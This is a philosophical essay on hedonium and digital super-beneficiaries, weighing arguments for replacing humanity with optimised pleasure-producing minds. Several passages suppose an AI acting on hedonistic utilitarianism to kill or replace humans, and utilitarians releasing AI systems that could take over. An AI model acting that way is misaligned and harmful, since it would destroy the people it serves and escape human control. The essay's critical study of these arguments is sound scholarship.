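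The case for super-beneficiaries doesn't depend on hedonism. If welfare consists in satisfied preferences, a designer could give a mind preferences that are very easy to satisfy, such as that there be at least fourteen stars. If several things make a life go better, a digital mind might have deeper friendships than humans can and pursue elaborate projects for centuries without losing interest. So someone who objects to hedonium because nothing in it thinks or loves would need a different objection to super-beneficiaries.

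The most efficient size for a mind depends on how its welfare grows with the resources it uses. A block of hedonium might contain vast numbers of tiny super-beneficiaries if welfare grows more slowly than resource use, or just one or a few giant ones if it grows faster. Shulman and Bostrom think it would be a suspicious coincidence if the best size happened to be the human one.

*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* argues that Shulman and Bostrom conflate two ways of outweighing human interests. They define a super-beneficiary as an individual that uses resources very well, but the first route they list is rapid copying, which produces more minds without making any of them better at using resources. The objection seems fair, and it matters for hedonium because tiny circuits would outweigh a human only by their numbers, which depends on whether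 pleasure can be added up across minds.

### Units of pleasure

Shulman asked how many units of pleasure, or "hedons", a joule of energy could produce, and by default expected it to produce as many units of pain. Knutsson replies that this is hard to assess without knowing what a hedon is. Suppose someone asks whether fear or pride is more energy-efficient, and measures them in "fearons" and "pridons". Nobody could answer without knowing how much fear makes one fearon. Knutsson also doubts that pleasure comes in quantities that can be added and subtracted. If it doesn't, a better measuring instrument might not help.

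People can at least rank pleasures. Moen, in *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains*, observes that it makes sense to call eating bread less pleasurable than eating cookies but more pleasurable than eating flour. But a ranking does not determine totals. If flour scores 1, bread 2 and cookies 3, two people eating bread have the same total as one person eating flour and another eating cookies. If cookies score 10, which fits the ranking equally well, the second pair has the higher total, 11 to 4. An optimiser therefore needs the correct scores to choose between designs.

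A common proposal is to take as the unit the just noticeable difference, the smallest change in pleasure that the person feeling it can detect. Knutsson grants that one can perhaps imagine an experiment that finds such steps for moderate pleasures in humans. It is much less clear what would count as a step for optimised hardware. Knutsson also imagines a system that produces as many just noticeable differences as possible, and says it might strike some of us as having cheated. For example, a person might be able to tell apart 100 levels between indifference and ecstasy, while a machine tells apart 10,000 between indifference and mild contentment. By this measure, the mildly contented machine has a hundred times as much pleasure as the ecstatic person. Other units may avoid this result, but they would also need a defence.

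Adding up pleasure over a life also requires a choice between clock time and subjective time, meaning time as the mind experiences it. Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could run thousands of times faster than human ones, and that subjective time is the one that counts. On their view, a mind that fits a thousand years of experience into one calendar year gets a thousand years of pleasure. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* treats the choice as an open question. It also asks whether equally intense feelings could differ in how conscious they are, which would add another quantity to the calculation.

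Some comparisons of pleasure don't need a unit. If Bostrom is right about duplicates, two identical blissful circuits contain twice as much pleasure as one, so an optimiser that already had a design could sensibly make as many copies as possible. But without a unit it could not work out which design was best, and hedonium is by definition the best one. This is a problem for total hedonistic utilitarianism, which needs totals for ordinary populations too. Hedonism about welfare needs less, since it could be true that only pleasure benefits anyone even if there were often no exact answer to how much more pleasure one life contains than another.

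### Pleasure without memory, wants or judgment

Bostrom's reward circuit raises the question of whether anyone would be there to enjoy the pleasure. Plato raised a similar worry in the *Philebus*. Heathwood describes how Socrates imagines a life of pleasure without knowledge, which Socrates calls the life of an oyster. Lacking knowledge, someone living it would not remember past pleasures, anticipate future ones or even be aware of present ones.

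A hedonist can fairly easily accept that pleasure requires neither memory nor anticipation. A pleasure that someone forgets a minute later was still a pleasure, and people enjoy things they didn't expect. Whether pleasure can also exist without any attitude to it at the time depends on what pleasure is.

On a felt-quality theory, an experience is pleasant because of how it feels. In the simplest version, pleasure is a single sensation that eating chocolate, hearing music and winning a game can all cause. A circuit that produced this sensation would contain pleasure even if nothing in the circuit wanted it, remembered it or judged it good. This theory fits Bostrom's stripped-down hedonium best.

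Pleasures feel very different from one another, which is a problem for the simple version. Moen's examples include having a massage, scoring a goal and listening to Rachmaninoff. Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian, looked for a quality common to all pleasures and could not find one. Moen proposes instead that pleasure and pain are opposite sides of a dimension along which experiences vary. Shelly Kagan, whom Moen names as a forerunner of this view, compared pleasantness to loudness. A trumpet and a thunderclap can both be loud without containing an extra sound called loudness.

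This version does not require wants or judgments either, but it suggests that hedonium could not be pleasure alone, just as there cannot be loudness without a sound. The circuit would need to have some pleasant sensation, perhaps of warmth or sweetness. That would fit Berridge's comparison of pleasure to a gloss. The optimiser would have to simulate a little more than pleasure, though it could still leave out the tongue and the outside world.

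On an attitudinal theory, the circuit would also need a subject that favours the sensation, and how complex the subject's mind must be depends on the attitude. For Heathwood, a sensation is a pleasure if its subject wants it to be occurring, for its own sake. Richard Brandt held that a pleasant experience makes a person want it to continue, which seems to require some sense of time. Sidgwick's definition requires even more, because it describes pleasure as a feeling that intelligent beings at least implicitly regard as desirable.

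A circuit that produced a sensation but no attitude towards it would contain no pleasure on any of these definitions. The optimiser would have to add something that wants or likes the sensation, and on Sidgwick's definition it might also have to add intelligence. But none of the definitions requires language or a memory of yesterday. Hedonium is therefore still possible on an attitudinal theory, though it would have to be more complex.

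It also doesn't supply a unit of pleasure. Even if we measure pleasure by the strength of desire, choices alone cannot show that one circuit likes its sensation more than another does. Shulman and Bostrom point out that an agent's choices reveal only how strong its preferences are relative to each other. An agent whose preferences were all a million times stronger would make exactly the same choices.

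Felt-quality and attitudinal theories of pleasure both raise problems for a hedonist. Heathwood asks readers to imagine a creature that has the supposed feeling of pleasure but is not at all attracted to it. It seems wrong to say that this creature is getting any pleasure, let alone that its life is going well. A hedonist who accepts a felt-quality theory and approves of the barest hedonium may have to say both things about a whole galaxy of it. Moen objects that attitudinal theories get the explanation backwards. People want pancakes because pancakes taste good, but an attitudinal theory implies that the taste is good because people want it. Moen also thinks someone can be pleasantly surprised before having time to form a desire.

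Pearce thinks utilitronium leaves people cold partly because they expect to lose their sense of self in its uniform bliss. But people rarely complain that an orgasm lasts too long or regret losing their sense of identity during it. Pearce adds that orgasmic bliss has no "intentional object", meaning it is not about anything. The comparison makes it plausible that great pleasure needs little reflection or sense of self. It does not show that pleasure can exist without wanting, because people in that state usually want it to go on.

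### Whether digital systems could feel it

Bostrom's version of hedonium works only if a computer can have feelings. Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people about this in February and March 2025 for *Futures with Digital Minds*, which defines a digital mind as any computer system capable of subjective experience. The respondents were 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, 20 other academics, including philosophers and cognitive scientists, and 4 people who claimed no specific expertise.

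The median participant thought it 90% likely that digital minds are possible in principle and 73% likely that someone will ever create one. The median probability of one existing by 2030 was 20%, rising to 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who find digital minds plausible or important, which fits the differences between groups. The median probability of a digital mind existing by 2040 was about 50% among both digital-minds researchers and AI specialists, 35% among philosophers and scientists, and 15% among the seven forecasters.

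Participants were more sceptical about super-beneficiaries. Caviola and Saad asked them to suppose that the first digital mind is a machine-learning system created by 2040, and to estimate what share of digital welfare ten years later would come from minds with over 1,000 times a typical human's capacity for welfare. The most common answer was zero and the median was 7.5%. Some thought welfare would not grow in proportion to computing power. Others doubted that "1,000 times human welfare" means anything, which is close to Knutsson's objection. Several doubted that anyone could build such minds in only ten years.

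The survey bears on hedonium only indirectly. Participants had to ignore systems with much less capacity for welfare than a typical human, and a single stripped-down reward circuit might be such a system. One argument they gave for digital minds starts with replacing a person's neurons one by one with artificial parts while preserving how everything functions. It seems implausible that the person's experience would disappear while their thinking carried on as before, so experience probably doesn't depend on biology. This argument supports the idea that a faithful digital copy of a brain could feel. But it gives much less support to the idea that a brain fragment run at low resolution with lookup tables could feel, because it depends on preserving the functions that Bostrom's AI would cut.

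In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider language agents, existing AI systems that combine a large language model with stored records of observations, goals and plans. In a simulated town called Smallville, one agent had the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, and it invited the other residents and asked what activities they would like. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that, according to a wide range of philosophical theories, agents like this have beliefs and desires.

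Their conclusion depends on which theory of pleasure is true. If a felt-quality theory is true, they think language agents probably have no pleasure, because they see little reason to expect the agents' internal representations to have the right structure. If an attitudinal theory is true, the agents may already have pleasure, or could with a small design change. For example, the language model could be made to reason after each action about how far that action had promoted the agent's goals.

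Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also distinguish sensory pleasure from propositional pleasure, which is being pleased that something is true, such as that the shop is open. They see little reason to deny that language agents can have propositional pleasure, and on some versions of hedonism that would be enough for well-being. In their view, well-being does not require consciousness. Most of Caviola and Saad's participants doubted that a computer system could have welfare without subjective experience, and a hedonist who cares about how a life feels has to agree with them. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) suggests that digital minds might have strong desires but lack many or all conscious experiences.

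Language agents have the memory, planning and language that Bostrom's AI would remove to make hedonium, but they may lack the feeling it would keep. On an attitudinal theory, the party planner is a better candidate for pleasure than the bare reward circuit, but on a felt-quality theory the circuit may be the better candidate.

If no computer can feel anything, hedonium would have to be made of something else, perhaps living nerve tissue in vats. The tissue would probably be slower and use more resources than software, and the optimiser could not replace its neurons with lookup tables. But it would still be hedonium if nothing else could produce more pleasure from the same resources.

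## From hedonism to replacing humanity: the argument and its premises

The argument for replacing humanity combines hedonism about welfare with several other premises. Hedonism alone does not commit anyone to building hedonium, let alone to giving up the world's farmland for it.

1. How good an outcome is depends only on how well the lives in it go for those who live them.
2. Only pleasure makes a life go better, and only pain or displeasure makes it go worse.
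3. Pleasure and pain add up across beings, so the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of pleasure minus pain.
4. Beings who will exist only if we create them count as much in that sum as beings who exist already.
5. Hedonium is feasible, and produces more pleasure from the same resources than human lives do.
6. We ought to bring about the best outcome we can.
7. So we ought to turn the resources that keep humans alive, and everything else within reach, into hedonium.

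Total hedonistic utilitarianism supplies all of these premises except the fifth, which is about engineering and the nature of minds. Someone could also accept the others but reject the sixth, agreeing that a universe of hedonium would be the best one possible while denying that anybody should make it.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A world has 1,000 units of resources. A contented human uses 10 units and yields 1 unit of pleasure. A wireheaded human also uses 10 but yields 5, while a piece of hedonium uses 1 and yields 5.

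| Use of the 1,000 units | Number of beings | Pleasure of each | Total pleasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contented humans | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Wireheaded humans | 100 | 5 | 500 |
| Hedonium | 1,000 | 5 | 5,000 |

Judged by total pleasure, hedonium is ten times as good as wireheading and fifty times as good as contentment. Judged by average pleasure, wireheading is better than contentment but only equal to hedonium, because both average 5. Using the average gives humanity little protection, because if engineers raised the yield of each piece of hedonium to 6, someone who cared about the average would want hedonium too.

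On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone, so creating happy beings does not offset harm to existing ones. Suppose the hundred contented humans already exist. Wireheading would give each of them 4 more units of pleasure. Replacing them with hedonium would give them nothing, and if it happened during their lifetimes, they would lose the rest of their lives. A hedonist who holds this view therefore has a reason to wirehead people but not to replace them.

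The case for wireheading needs fewer premises than the case for hedonium. It needs only hedonism about welfare and a duty, or at least a reason, to give people as much welfare as possible. If hedonism is true, wireheading is better for each of the hundred people, so there is no need to weigh one person's gain against another's loss or consider beings who don't exist. The case for hedonium also requires adding up pleasure across beings and counting possible beings. A hedonist who rejects either of these additional premises may be able to avoid the conclusion that humanity should be replaced, but still has to explain what would be wrong with wireheading humanity.

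### What a universe without people would lack

*If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) distinguishes the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. Nearly everyone agrees that the process would be bad if it involved suffering or early deaths. People who hold what Torres calls "further-loss views" think the state would also be bad, because of what the universe would then lack. For some, the loss is happy lives that never happen, which hedonium could make up for. Others have in mind things that hedonium could not replace, such as the poetry, sculpture, science and laughter mourned by the sole survivor of a plague in Mary Shelley's novel *The Last Man*. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that to value something is, very nearly, to want it to last, and that people recoil from extinction partly because so much of what they value would disappear.

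If any of this is good apart from what it does for those who enjoy it, welfarism is false and the argument fails at its first step. A welfarist can reply that a concert hall is worthless if nobody will enter it again, and that Scheffler has described what people care about, which may differ from what is good. This reply works well for the concert hall but is less convincing when the choice is between two universes with equal pleasure, only one of which contains songs, jokes and friendships.

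### Replacement without hedonism

Critics usually attack the hedonist premise with thought experiments such as Nozick's experience machine, but the case for replacing humanity can be made without hedonism. Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* argues that once we can design artificial creatures that live much better lives than ours and use resources more efficiently, we should end our own species and leave the resources to them. Unlike hedonium, these creatures could fall in love, write novels and appreciate the beauty of a theorem, but they would not inherit our ageing bodies, our cruelty or our habit of wanting things we can't have. Shiller finds it about as plausible that these creatures should replace all other animals on Earth, which would also end the suffering of wild animals.

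Replacing humanity wouldn't require anyone to die early. In Shiller's version, each generation might be much smaller than the one before, and the last humans would have their artificial descendants for company. Shiller doesn't insist that replacement is a duty, but calls it the good and decent thing for us to do as a species.

One might object that struggling with our weaknesses gives our lives depth. Shiller agrees that a life without obstacles could be happy but meaningless. But it would be remarkable luck if humans already had just the right amount of misfortune. We also don't teach children to mismanage money so that they will enjoy being solvent later. If some imperfections improve a life, designers could include them.

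Humans might also be worth keeping for the variety they add to the world, as gorillas and blue whales are. Shiller replies that artificial communities could vary far more than human ones do, and that a token human population would be enough to preserve the species. But Shiller admits that something of value would be lost if identical artificial creatures took over all of Earth's resources, however good their lives were. This counts against hedonium, at least in its uniform version.

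It does not count against Shiller's own creatures. The totals in the example stay the same if each piece of hedonium is replaced with an artificial novelist who uses 1 unit of resources and has 5 units of welfare.

### Adding up and the utility monster

Nozick's utility monster, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), is an objection to adding up pleasure across individuals. Suppose an apple gives most people 1 unit of pleasure but gives the monster 100. Anyone who wants the largest total should give the monster that apple and every apple after it, even if everybody else starves. In the worked example, a monster that got 6 units of pleasure from each unit of resources would produce 6,000 units if it had all the resources, so maximising the total would leave nothing for the hedonium or the humans.

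Derek Parfit replied that nobody can imagine a being with millions of times the well-being of a very fortunate person, so our reactions to the monster are not much of a guide. This reply is less useful for defending hedonium, because a piece of hedonium need not feel more than a human can. In the example, each piece feels what a wirehead feels, and the large total comes from the number of pieces. Still, people are also bad at imagining large numbers. Torres notes that a fourth death in a murder spree seems much worse to people than one more death in a war that has already killed nearly two million.

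The monster objection reflects a doubt about whether gains to some beings can make up for losses to others. Torres says utilitarians treat people as interchangeable containers of value. Someone who shares this doubt might compare beings one at a time to see who has most at stake, instead of adding up their pleasure. The humans in the example would still lose, because a piece of hedonium has 5 units of pleasure at stake and a contented human has 1. But suppose the hedonium came in a million smaller pieces, each using a thousandth of a unit and feeling 0.005 units of pleasure. The total would still be 5,000, but each piece would feel only a two-hundredth as much pleasure as a contented human. Comparing beings one at a time would then favour the humans, and so would comparing average pleasure.

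Refusing to add also has problems. Most people would save five drowning strangers rather than one, and the obvious reason is that five deaths are worse than one. A rule of always helping whoever is worst off also has its own monster, a wretched being that gains very little happiness from each unit of resources and stays worst off however much it gets. A more moderate view would allow adding in ordinary rescues but deny that any number of faint pleasures could outweigh a human life. A hedonist can hold this view, but must then give up the simple adding of pleasures that ranks hedonium best.

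### Beings who do not exist yet

Utilitarians disagree about whether possible beings count. According to Torres, Jan Narveson, who held a person-affecting form of utilitarianism, saw nothing bad in everyone freely deciding not to have children, even if humanity died out. Sidgwick thought that a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes". The disagreement matters because there could be so many of these beings. Torres reports an estimate that at least $10^{58}$ digital people could live in the part of the universe we might reach, which is more than $10^{48}$ for every human now alive.

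Shiller's case for counting them begins with climate change. Most people think it would be wrong to go on heating the planet for our own profit. But a large change in energy policy affects who meets whom and when they have children, so most of the people who would suffer in a hotter world would not exist if we chose differently. If their lives are worth living, heating the planet does not make them worse off. A strict person-affecting view therefore seems to give us no grounds for objecting to it.

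Shiller concludes that we must care how well off future people are, whoever they turn out to be. If it is wrong to make the future much worse for a small gain to ourselves, we presumably also have some reason to make it much better at a small sacrifice. The objection that harming people is worse than failing to benefit them does not fit easily here, because that distinction normally compares how someone fares with how the same person would have fared, and the two outcomes contain different people. Shiller adds that almost any large policy does some harm in the far future, so we could hardly do anything if benefits could not outweigh harms.

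This is a good argument against the strictest person-affecting views, but it isn't enough to justify hedonium. Caring how well off future beings are is different from caring how many of them there are. In the example, filling the future with hedonium raises each future being's pleasure from 1 to 5, but wireheading our descendants would do the same. The further increase in total pleasure, from 500 to 5,000, comes entirely from having more beings. Shiller's principle also applies only when people alive now would lose comparatively little, which rules out killing them.

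A person-affecting view gives reason to protect existing people rather than humanity as a species. Torres, who says with some qualifications that extinction is bad only because of suffering and lives cut short, would not object to a truly voluntary extinction. A hedonist with a person-affecting view would not object if the hundred people in the example happily chose to have no children and left everything to hedonium.

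The word "human" also causes confusion here. Torres points out that Bostrom has defined humanity as intelligent life that originates on Earth, and that Greaves and William MacAskill include non-biological descendants whose moral status is at least comparable to ours. By these definitions, an AI civilization could replace every member of *Homo sapiens* without causing human extinction. Hedonium would not qualify as intelligent life, though an AI that maintained it might.

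### Would hedonium be the best use of resources?

Denying that machines could feel anything is perhaps the easiest way to reject the argument. Shiller considers it very reasonable to doubt whether we could ever know that we had created an artificial mind. But this is a precarious position for anyone who finds the conclusion abhorrent, because a better understanding of minds might remove the doubt.

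Doubt about whether hedonium would feel as intended also has to be large to change the ranking. Let $p$ be the probability that it does, and suppose that otherwise it feels nothing. The expected total in the example is then $5{,}000\,p$, which exceeds the contented humans' 100 when $p$ is above 2% and the wireheads' 500 when $p$ is above 10%. But if failed hedonium felt 5 units of pain per piece, $p$ would have to be above 51% for hedonium to beat the contented humans.

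Shiller expects it to be easier to design good lives from scratch than to improve humans, whose bodies and minds evolution did not build for repair. Even a perfected human would need food and space. In the example, resource use accounts for the whole difference between the totals for wireheads and hedonium. If a wirehead used 1 unit of resources instead of 10, the two totals would be the same.

A stranger possibility is that no life contains more pleasure than suffering. Häggström (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, imagines an AI that discovers this and still tries to maximise total pleasure minus suffering. The highest possible total would be zero, so the AI would try to exterminate every sentient being and build nothing in their place. Knutsson (2017), in a paper on the ethics of killing everyone, defends the view that no experience rises above neutral, which would have a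 similar result. Knutsson describes feeling mainly relief after major accomplishments. If this view is right, hedonium is impossible, but a hedonistic utilitarian AI would be no safer for humans.

### From the best outcome to a duty

Many people believe that some acts, most clearly killing innocent people, are wrong even when they would bring about the best outcome. They can accept the argument's earlier premises but reject the claim that we ought to produce the most good. Utilitarians cannot reject that claim, which is why philosophers have long used mass killing as an objection to various forms of utilitarianism.

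Since the 1950s, what Knutsson calls the world destruction argument has usually been aimed at negative utilitarianism, the view that we should only minimise suffering. It says that a negative utilitarian who could kill everyone painlessly ought to do it. Knutsson replies that traditional utilitarians have the same problem. In one case, Suboptimal Earth, someone can kill all humans and replace them with new beings, such as brains in vats or sentient machines, whose total well-being would be slightly greater. In another, Suboptimal Paradise, the victims live in a world without any suffering. A traditional utilitarian has to say that the killing is right in both cases. Replacing humanity with hedonium would be an extreme version, with, say, 5,000 units of pleasure in place of 100, but a new total of 101 would be enough to justify the killing.

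Some utilitarians defend replacement. In a passage that Knutsson translates from Swedish, Torbjörn Tännsjö pictures a starry sky in which "each light that twinkles towards you is a blissful robot", and says that we should step down if such beings could live far better lives than ours. As far as Knutsson knows, Tännsjö has not defended killing anyone to bring this about. Knutsson thinks killing is easiest to justify when it prevents something worse, as when a police officer shoots someone who is about to attack a crowd, but killing contented people to make room for greater pleasure prevents no suffering.

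A more common reply is that killing everyone would almost never be the best option in practice. Utilitarians get more of what they want by cooperating with people who have other values, and a failed attempt might ruin the future they want. Knutsson accepts much of this, and finds it plausible that a careful, peaceful approach to advanced AI would be best even by utilitarian standards. But someone might one day be so confident in an AI's values that killing everyone would be the better option by those standards.

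R. M. Hare's subtler defence is that utilitarians should not calculate whether to kill people, because firm habits of restraint have better results than calculation. Knutsson objects that Hare's standard of right and wrong has not changed, so killing everyone would still be right if it had the best results, even if no decent person could do it. Also, the best habits for most people may not be the best for a president or the head of a company when vast amounts of well-being are at stake.

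A rule against killing would still allow humanity to be replaced gradually. Suppose the hundred people in the example live out their lives and have no children. Each death frees 10 units of resources, enough for ten pieces of hedonium, which yield 50 units of pleasure compared with the person's 1. Once all hundred people have died, the total reaches 5,000. Not every opponent of utilitarianism would object. Torres quotes the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who argues from contractualism, a theory that judges acts by principles nobody could reasonably reject. In her view, extinction would not be wrong if it did not involuntarily harm the interests of people alive at the time. Shiller allows that a right to reproductive freedom may let people go on having children, though it would be better if they didn't.

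### Leaving a share for humans

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asks what would happen if hedonistic utilitarianism were true and an AI acted on it. We would probably all die, because human brains are an inefficient way to produce pleasure. Bostrom suggests a compromise in which the AI turns almost everything into hedonium but leaves one galaxy, say the Milky Way, for humans and other animals. There would still be a hundred billion galaxies of hedonium.

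Shulman and Bostrom later described a more generous division between humans and super-beneficiaries. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a hostile essay by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, gives the shares as 99.99% for the super-beneficiaries and 0.01% for humans. If there were a hundred billion galaxies to divide, humans would get ten million. *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'* explains why both sides might agree to a division like this, whether or not it is the morally right one to aim for. A world with vast numbers of digital minds would produce far more than a world without them, so a tiny share could still leave humans well off.

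The worked example shows how much the proposal depends on that growth. With only 1,000 units of resources, the humans would get a tenth of a unit, enough to support a hundredth of a person. But if digital minds had increased the world's resources to 10 million units, the humans would get 1,000, as much as all hundred of them use now. The other 9,999,000 units would support hedonium with 49,995,000 units of pleasure, and the humans would add 100. Using everything for hedonium would yield 50 million, so keeping the humans reduces total pleasure by 4,900 units, or about 0.01% of the maximum.

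Häggström thinks it is a mistake to measure the loss as a fraction. The hedonium in other galaxies will exist either way, so someone who sets aside the Milky Way is deciding only what happens there. The Milky Way might hold $10^{24}$ thriving beings as a preserve but $10^{45}$ even happier ones otherwise. If hedonistic utilitarianism is true, Häggström argues, choosing the preserve would be far worse than any other immoral act committed on Earth. Pointing to the other galaxies would be like excusing a murder because seven billion other people were still alive. In the example, the 4,900 units lost are 49 times the total pleasure of the people who get to live as a result.

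Häggström would nonetheless be inclined to choose the preserve too. Bostrom says that preferring it means not always putting morality first, but is consistent with giving morality great weight. Häggström disputes the second claim. Bostrom doesn't say that choosing the preserve would be permissible if hedonistic utilitarianism were true.

The preserve makes more sense as a response to moral uncertainty. Someone might think hedonistic utilitarianism is equally likely to be true or a terrible mistake. A 99.99% split achieves nearly everything that matters if the theory is true, and avoids exterminating humanity if it isn't. But this is a compromise between the two possibilities. If the person instead weighted the value at stake under each theory by its probability, astronomical quantities of pleasure could outweigh everything else, including the preserve.

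Humans may not get to choose a superintelligent AI's values. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) considers three controversial assumptions together: that there is an objectively true morality, that any sufficiently intelligent AI could discover it, and that whatever discovered it would have to act on it. If all three hold and hedonistic utilitarianism is the true morality, building a superintelligent AI would doom us. Häggström doubts that all three hold. If they don't, we might be able to give the AI whatever values we like, and would have to choose between what is best for humanity and what is best for the universe.

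### The 2026 dispute about utilitarians in AI companies

Hendrycks published *Suicidal Compassion* in September 2026 as a warning about the people who build AI. According to the essay, a large fraction of them are utilitarians or lean heavily that way, and some might accept human extinction if it led to a universe full of blissful AI systems. Hendrycks allows that perhaps none of them would endorse extinction, but worries about the risks they might consider worth taking. For example, if the public voted to limit the power of AI systems and keep humans in control of society, utilitarians who thought this would prevent too much future happiness might be tempted to release AI systems that could take over.

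Hendrycks's only figures come from Andrew Critch, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley. Critch estimates that roughly one in ten AI professionals would accept the end of humanity because they think AI will be morally better than we are and would improve the universe by replacing us. About another 5% would accept it because they think AI will be fitter to survive. These are informal estimates, not survey results. They also don't measure support for utilitarianism, since someone could think AI will be morally better because it will be more honest or less violent.

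Hendrycks also describes marriages, friendships and former jobs that connect senior people at Anthropic to effective altruism, a movement with utilitarian leanings. These connections are weak evidence of what anyone would do in a crisis. Some published arguments he quotes are more relevant. The philosopher Matthew Adelstein has argued for handing control to "philosophically reflective AIs", and Tom Davidson, of the research group Forethought, has written that a human takeover might be worse than an AI takeover. But as Hendrycks acknowledges, Davidson was comparing AI control with one person ruling the world. Neither argument, as Hendrycks quotes it, calls for human extinction.

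In December, Torres (2026) made a related charge in *The Profoundly Dangerous Intersection of AI Welfare and Utilitarian Ethics*, warning that utilitarians in AI companies could persuade governments to grant AI systems moral standing, which would provide an ethical pretext for putting human needs second. Torres, who spent ten years in the movement that hopes for a digital future, points to Anthropic's research programme on the welfare of its models and its ban on users who abuse Claude. Torres also cites a post by Elon Musk that likened humanity to a "biological bootloader" for superintelligence, and Google co-founder Larry Page's claim that digital life is the natural next step in cosmic evolution.

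Musk's and Page's remarks are poor evidence about utilitarians, because they concern intelligence and evolution rather than happiness. Hendrycks puts Page among the "accelerationists", a separate group who want to maximise things like intelligence and energy use. Research on AI welfare doesn't require utilitarianism. Most moral views give some weight to suffering, and someone can oppose cruelty to a sentient machine without adding its pleasure to a sum that might outweigh human lives. But Torres is right that if machines had moral standing, adding up pleasure that way would have drastic consequences.

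Utilitarians can answer that an AI that escaped its makers' control would probably not care about anyone's pleasure, so people who want a happy universe have a strong reason to prevent a takeover. Effective altruists have put a great deal of effort into reducing the risk of human extinction. A utilitarian may also doubt that AI systems can feel anything, or fear that they would suffer. Most people dislike where impartiality leads, but that is not enough to refute it, since slave owners would have disliked where it led too.

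Hendrycks prefers Eigenism, the theory that people should give more weight to the well-being of those they are more closely connected with. In the worked example, hedonium gets fifty times as much pleasure from each unit of resources as a contented human does. Using the resources for humans is therefore better only if we give hedonium's pleasure less than a fiftieth of the weight we give human pleasure, and more efficient hedonium would require an even smaller weight. But weighting by connection could also excuse indifference to people in distant countries.

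The utilitarian answers work best against an AI that nobody controls or that feels nothing. They offer much less protection if an AI could reliably fill the universe with pleasure, because a convinced total utilitarian would then have no reason in principle to keep humans. Such a person might still stick to an agreement to share resources, or hesitate because the theory could be wrong. Critch's estimates don't show how many people in AI companies would do either.

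## Whether the conclusion refutes hedonism

The case for replacing humanity with hedonium has several premises besides hedonism, so if its conclusion is wrong, any of those premises could be the false one. A reductio of hedonism about welfare therefore works best when it compares individual lives. The critic describes two lives, stipulates that one contains at least as much pleasure as the other, and asks whether it is at least as good for whoever lives it. If it isn't, something besides pleasure and pain affects how well a life goes.

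Philosophers since Plato have imagined pleasant lives that each lack something different. Only a few of these cases have much to do with wireheading or hedonium.

### Oysters

In Plato's *Philebus*, Socrates and Protarchus agree that the good must be sufficient, so that someone who had it would need nothing more. Protarchus says he would gladly spend his whole life enjoying the greatest pleasures and would need nothing else. Socrates replies that without mind, memory and knowledge, this would be the life of a mollusc such as an oyster, which leaves Protarchus speechless. Protarchus also rejects a life of thought without pleasure, and says that everyone would choose a mixture of the two. Socrates concludes that neither pleasure nor thought can be the good by itself.

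This mollusc resembles Bostrom's bare reward circuit, since it has the greatest pleasures and almost no mind. Socrates also claims that it would not know it was enjoying itself. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* gives the usual reply that pleasure is a conscious experience, so a sensation that nobody is aware of cannot be a pleasure. Being aware of a pleasure also doesn't require the thought "I am enjoying this", which a baby presumably doesn't have when it enjoys milk. If the mollusc is conscious of its pleasure, it still lacks memory and foresight, but it feels wonderful, and the hedonist can say that it has a very good life.

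G. E. Moore quotes the exchange in *Hedonism*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903). He thought people might some day be able to produce the most intense pleasure without being conscious of it, and that such pleasure would be comparatively worthless. He admitted that this did little damage to hedonism, because hedonists had mostly meant conscious pleasure. His larger claim was that even conscious pleasure is worth far less than other things. He said we can see this by considering such pleasure entirely apart from whatever usually accompanies it.

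Hedonium is about as close as matter could come to Moore's isolated pleasure. But Moore was asking what is good, and he thought "good for me" added nothing to that. Someone can agree with him that a universe of isolated pleasure would be a poor one and still think that each piece of hedonium is doing as well as anything could, so their agreement gives them a reason to reject welfarism but not yet hedonism.

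Later versions of the oyster example involve much weaker pleasures and much longer lives. The British philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart compared a human life with an "oyster-like" one that has very little consciousness and only slightly more pleasure than pain. Kraut (2017) explains in *Oysters and Experience Machines* that McTaggart thought the oyster-like life would be better if it lasted long enough, however much knowledge, love and virtue the human life contained. For example, a human who averages 100 units of pleasure a year for eighty years gets 8,000 in total. An oyster that gets 1 unit a year overtakes the human after 8,000 years, and after eight billion years it has had a million times as much.

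McTaggart accepted this conclusion, but most people don't, and the philosopher Roger Crisp turned the comparison into a test. BLTC Research's *Haydn and the Oyster* reproduces the passage from Crisp's 1997 book on Mill. In it, you are a soul in heaven choosing a life on Earth. You can be the composer Joseph Haydn, who will write wonderful music, travel, be popular and die at 77, or an oyster whose only pleasure is like "floating very drunk in a warm bath". An angel offers to make the oyster's life as long as you like. Bentham's hedonism implies that you should choose the oyster's life if it is long enough.

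Kraut describes several ways to resist. One is that an oyster may have no conception of itself as something that lasts, in which case it has a good now and another later but never accumulates more good over time. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Quality of Life* states the consequence that one oyster's indefinitely long life would be no different from an endless series of oysters that each lived for a few days. A hedonist can accept this reply because it doesn't add a second good to pleasure. But the reply turns a case about one life into a question about adding up pleasure across many, and hedonium circuits without a lasting self would raise the same question.

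Alternatively, the oyster's pleasure might do it less good as time goes on. If the first year is worth 1 unit of welfare and each later year is worth 1% less than the year before, the total never exceeds 100, even if the oyster lives for ever. But the pleasure feels the same in the last year as in the first, so a hedonist has no obvious reason to discount it. Discounting pain in the same way would also imply that the thousandth year of torment was almost harmless.

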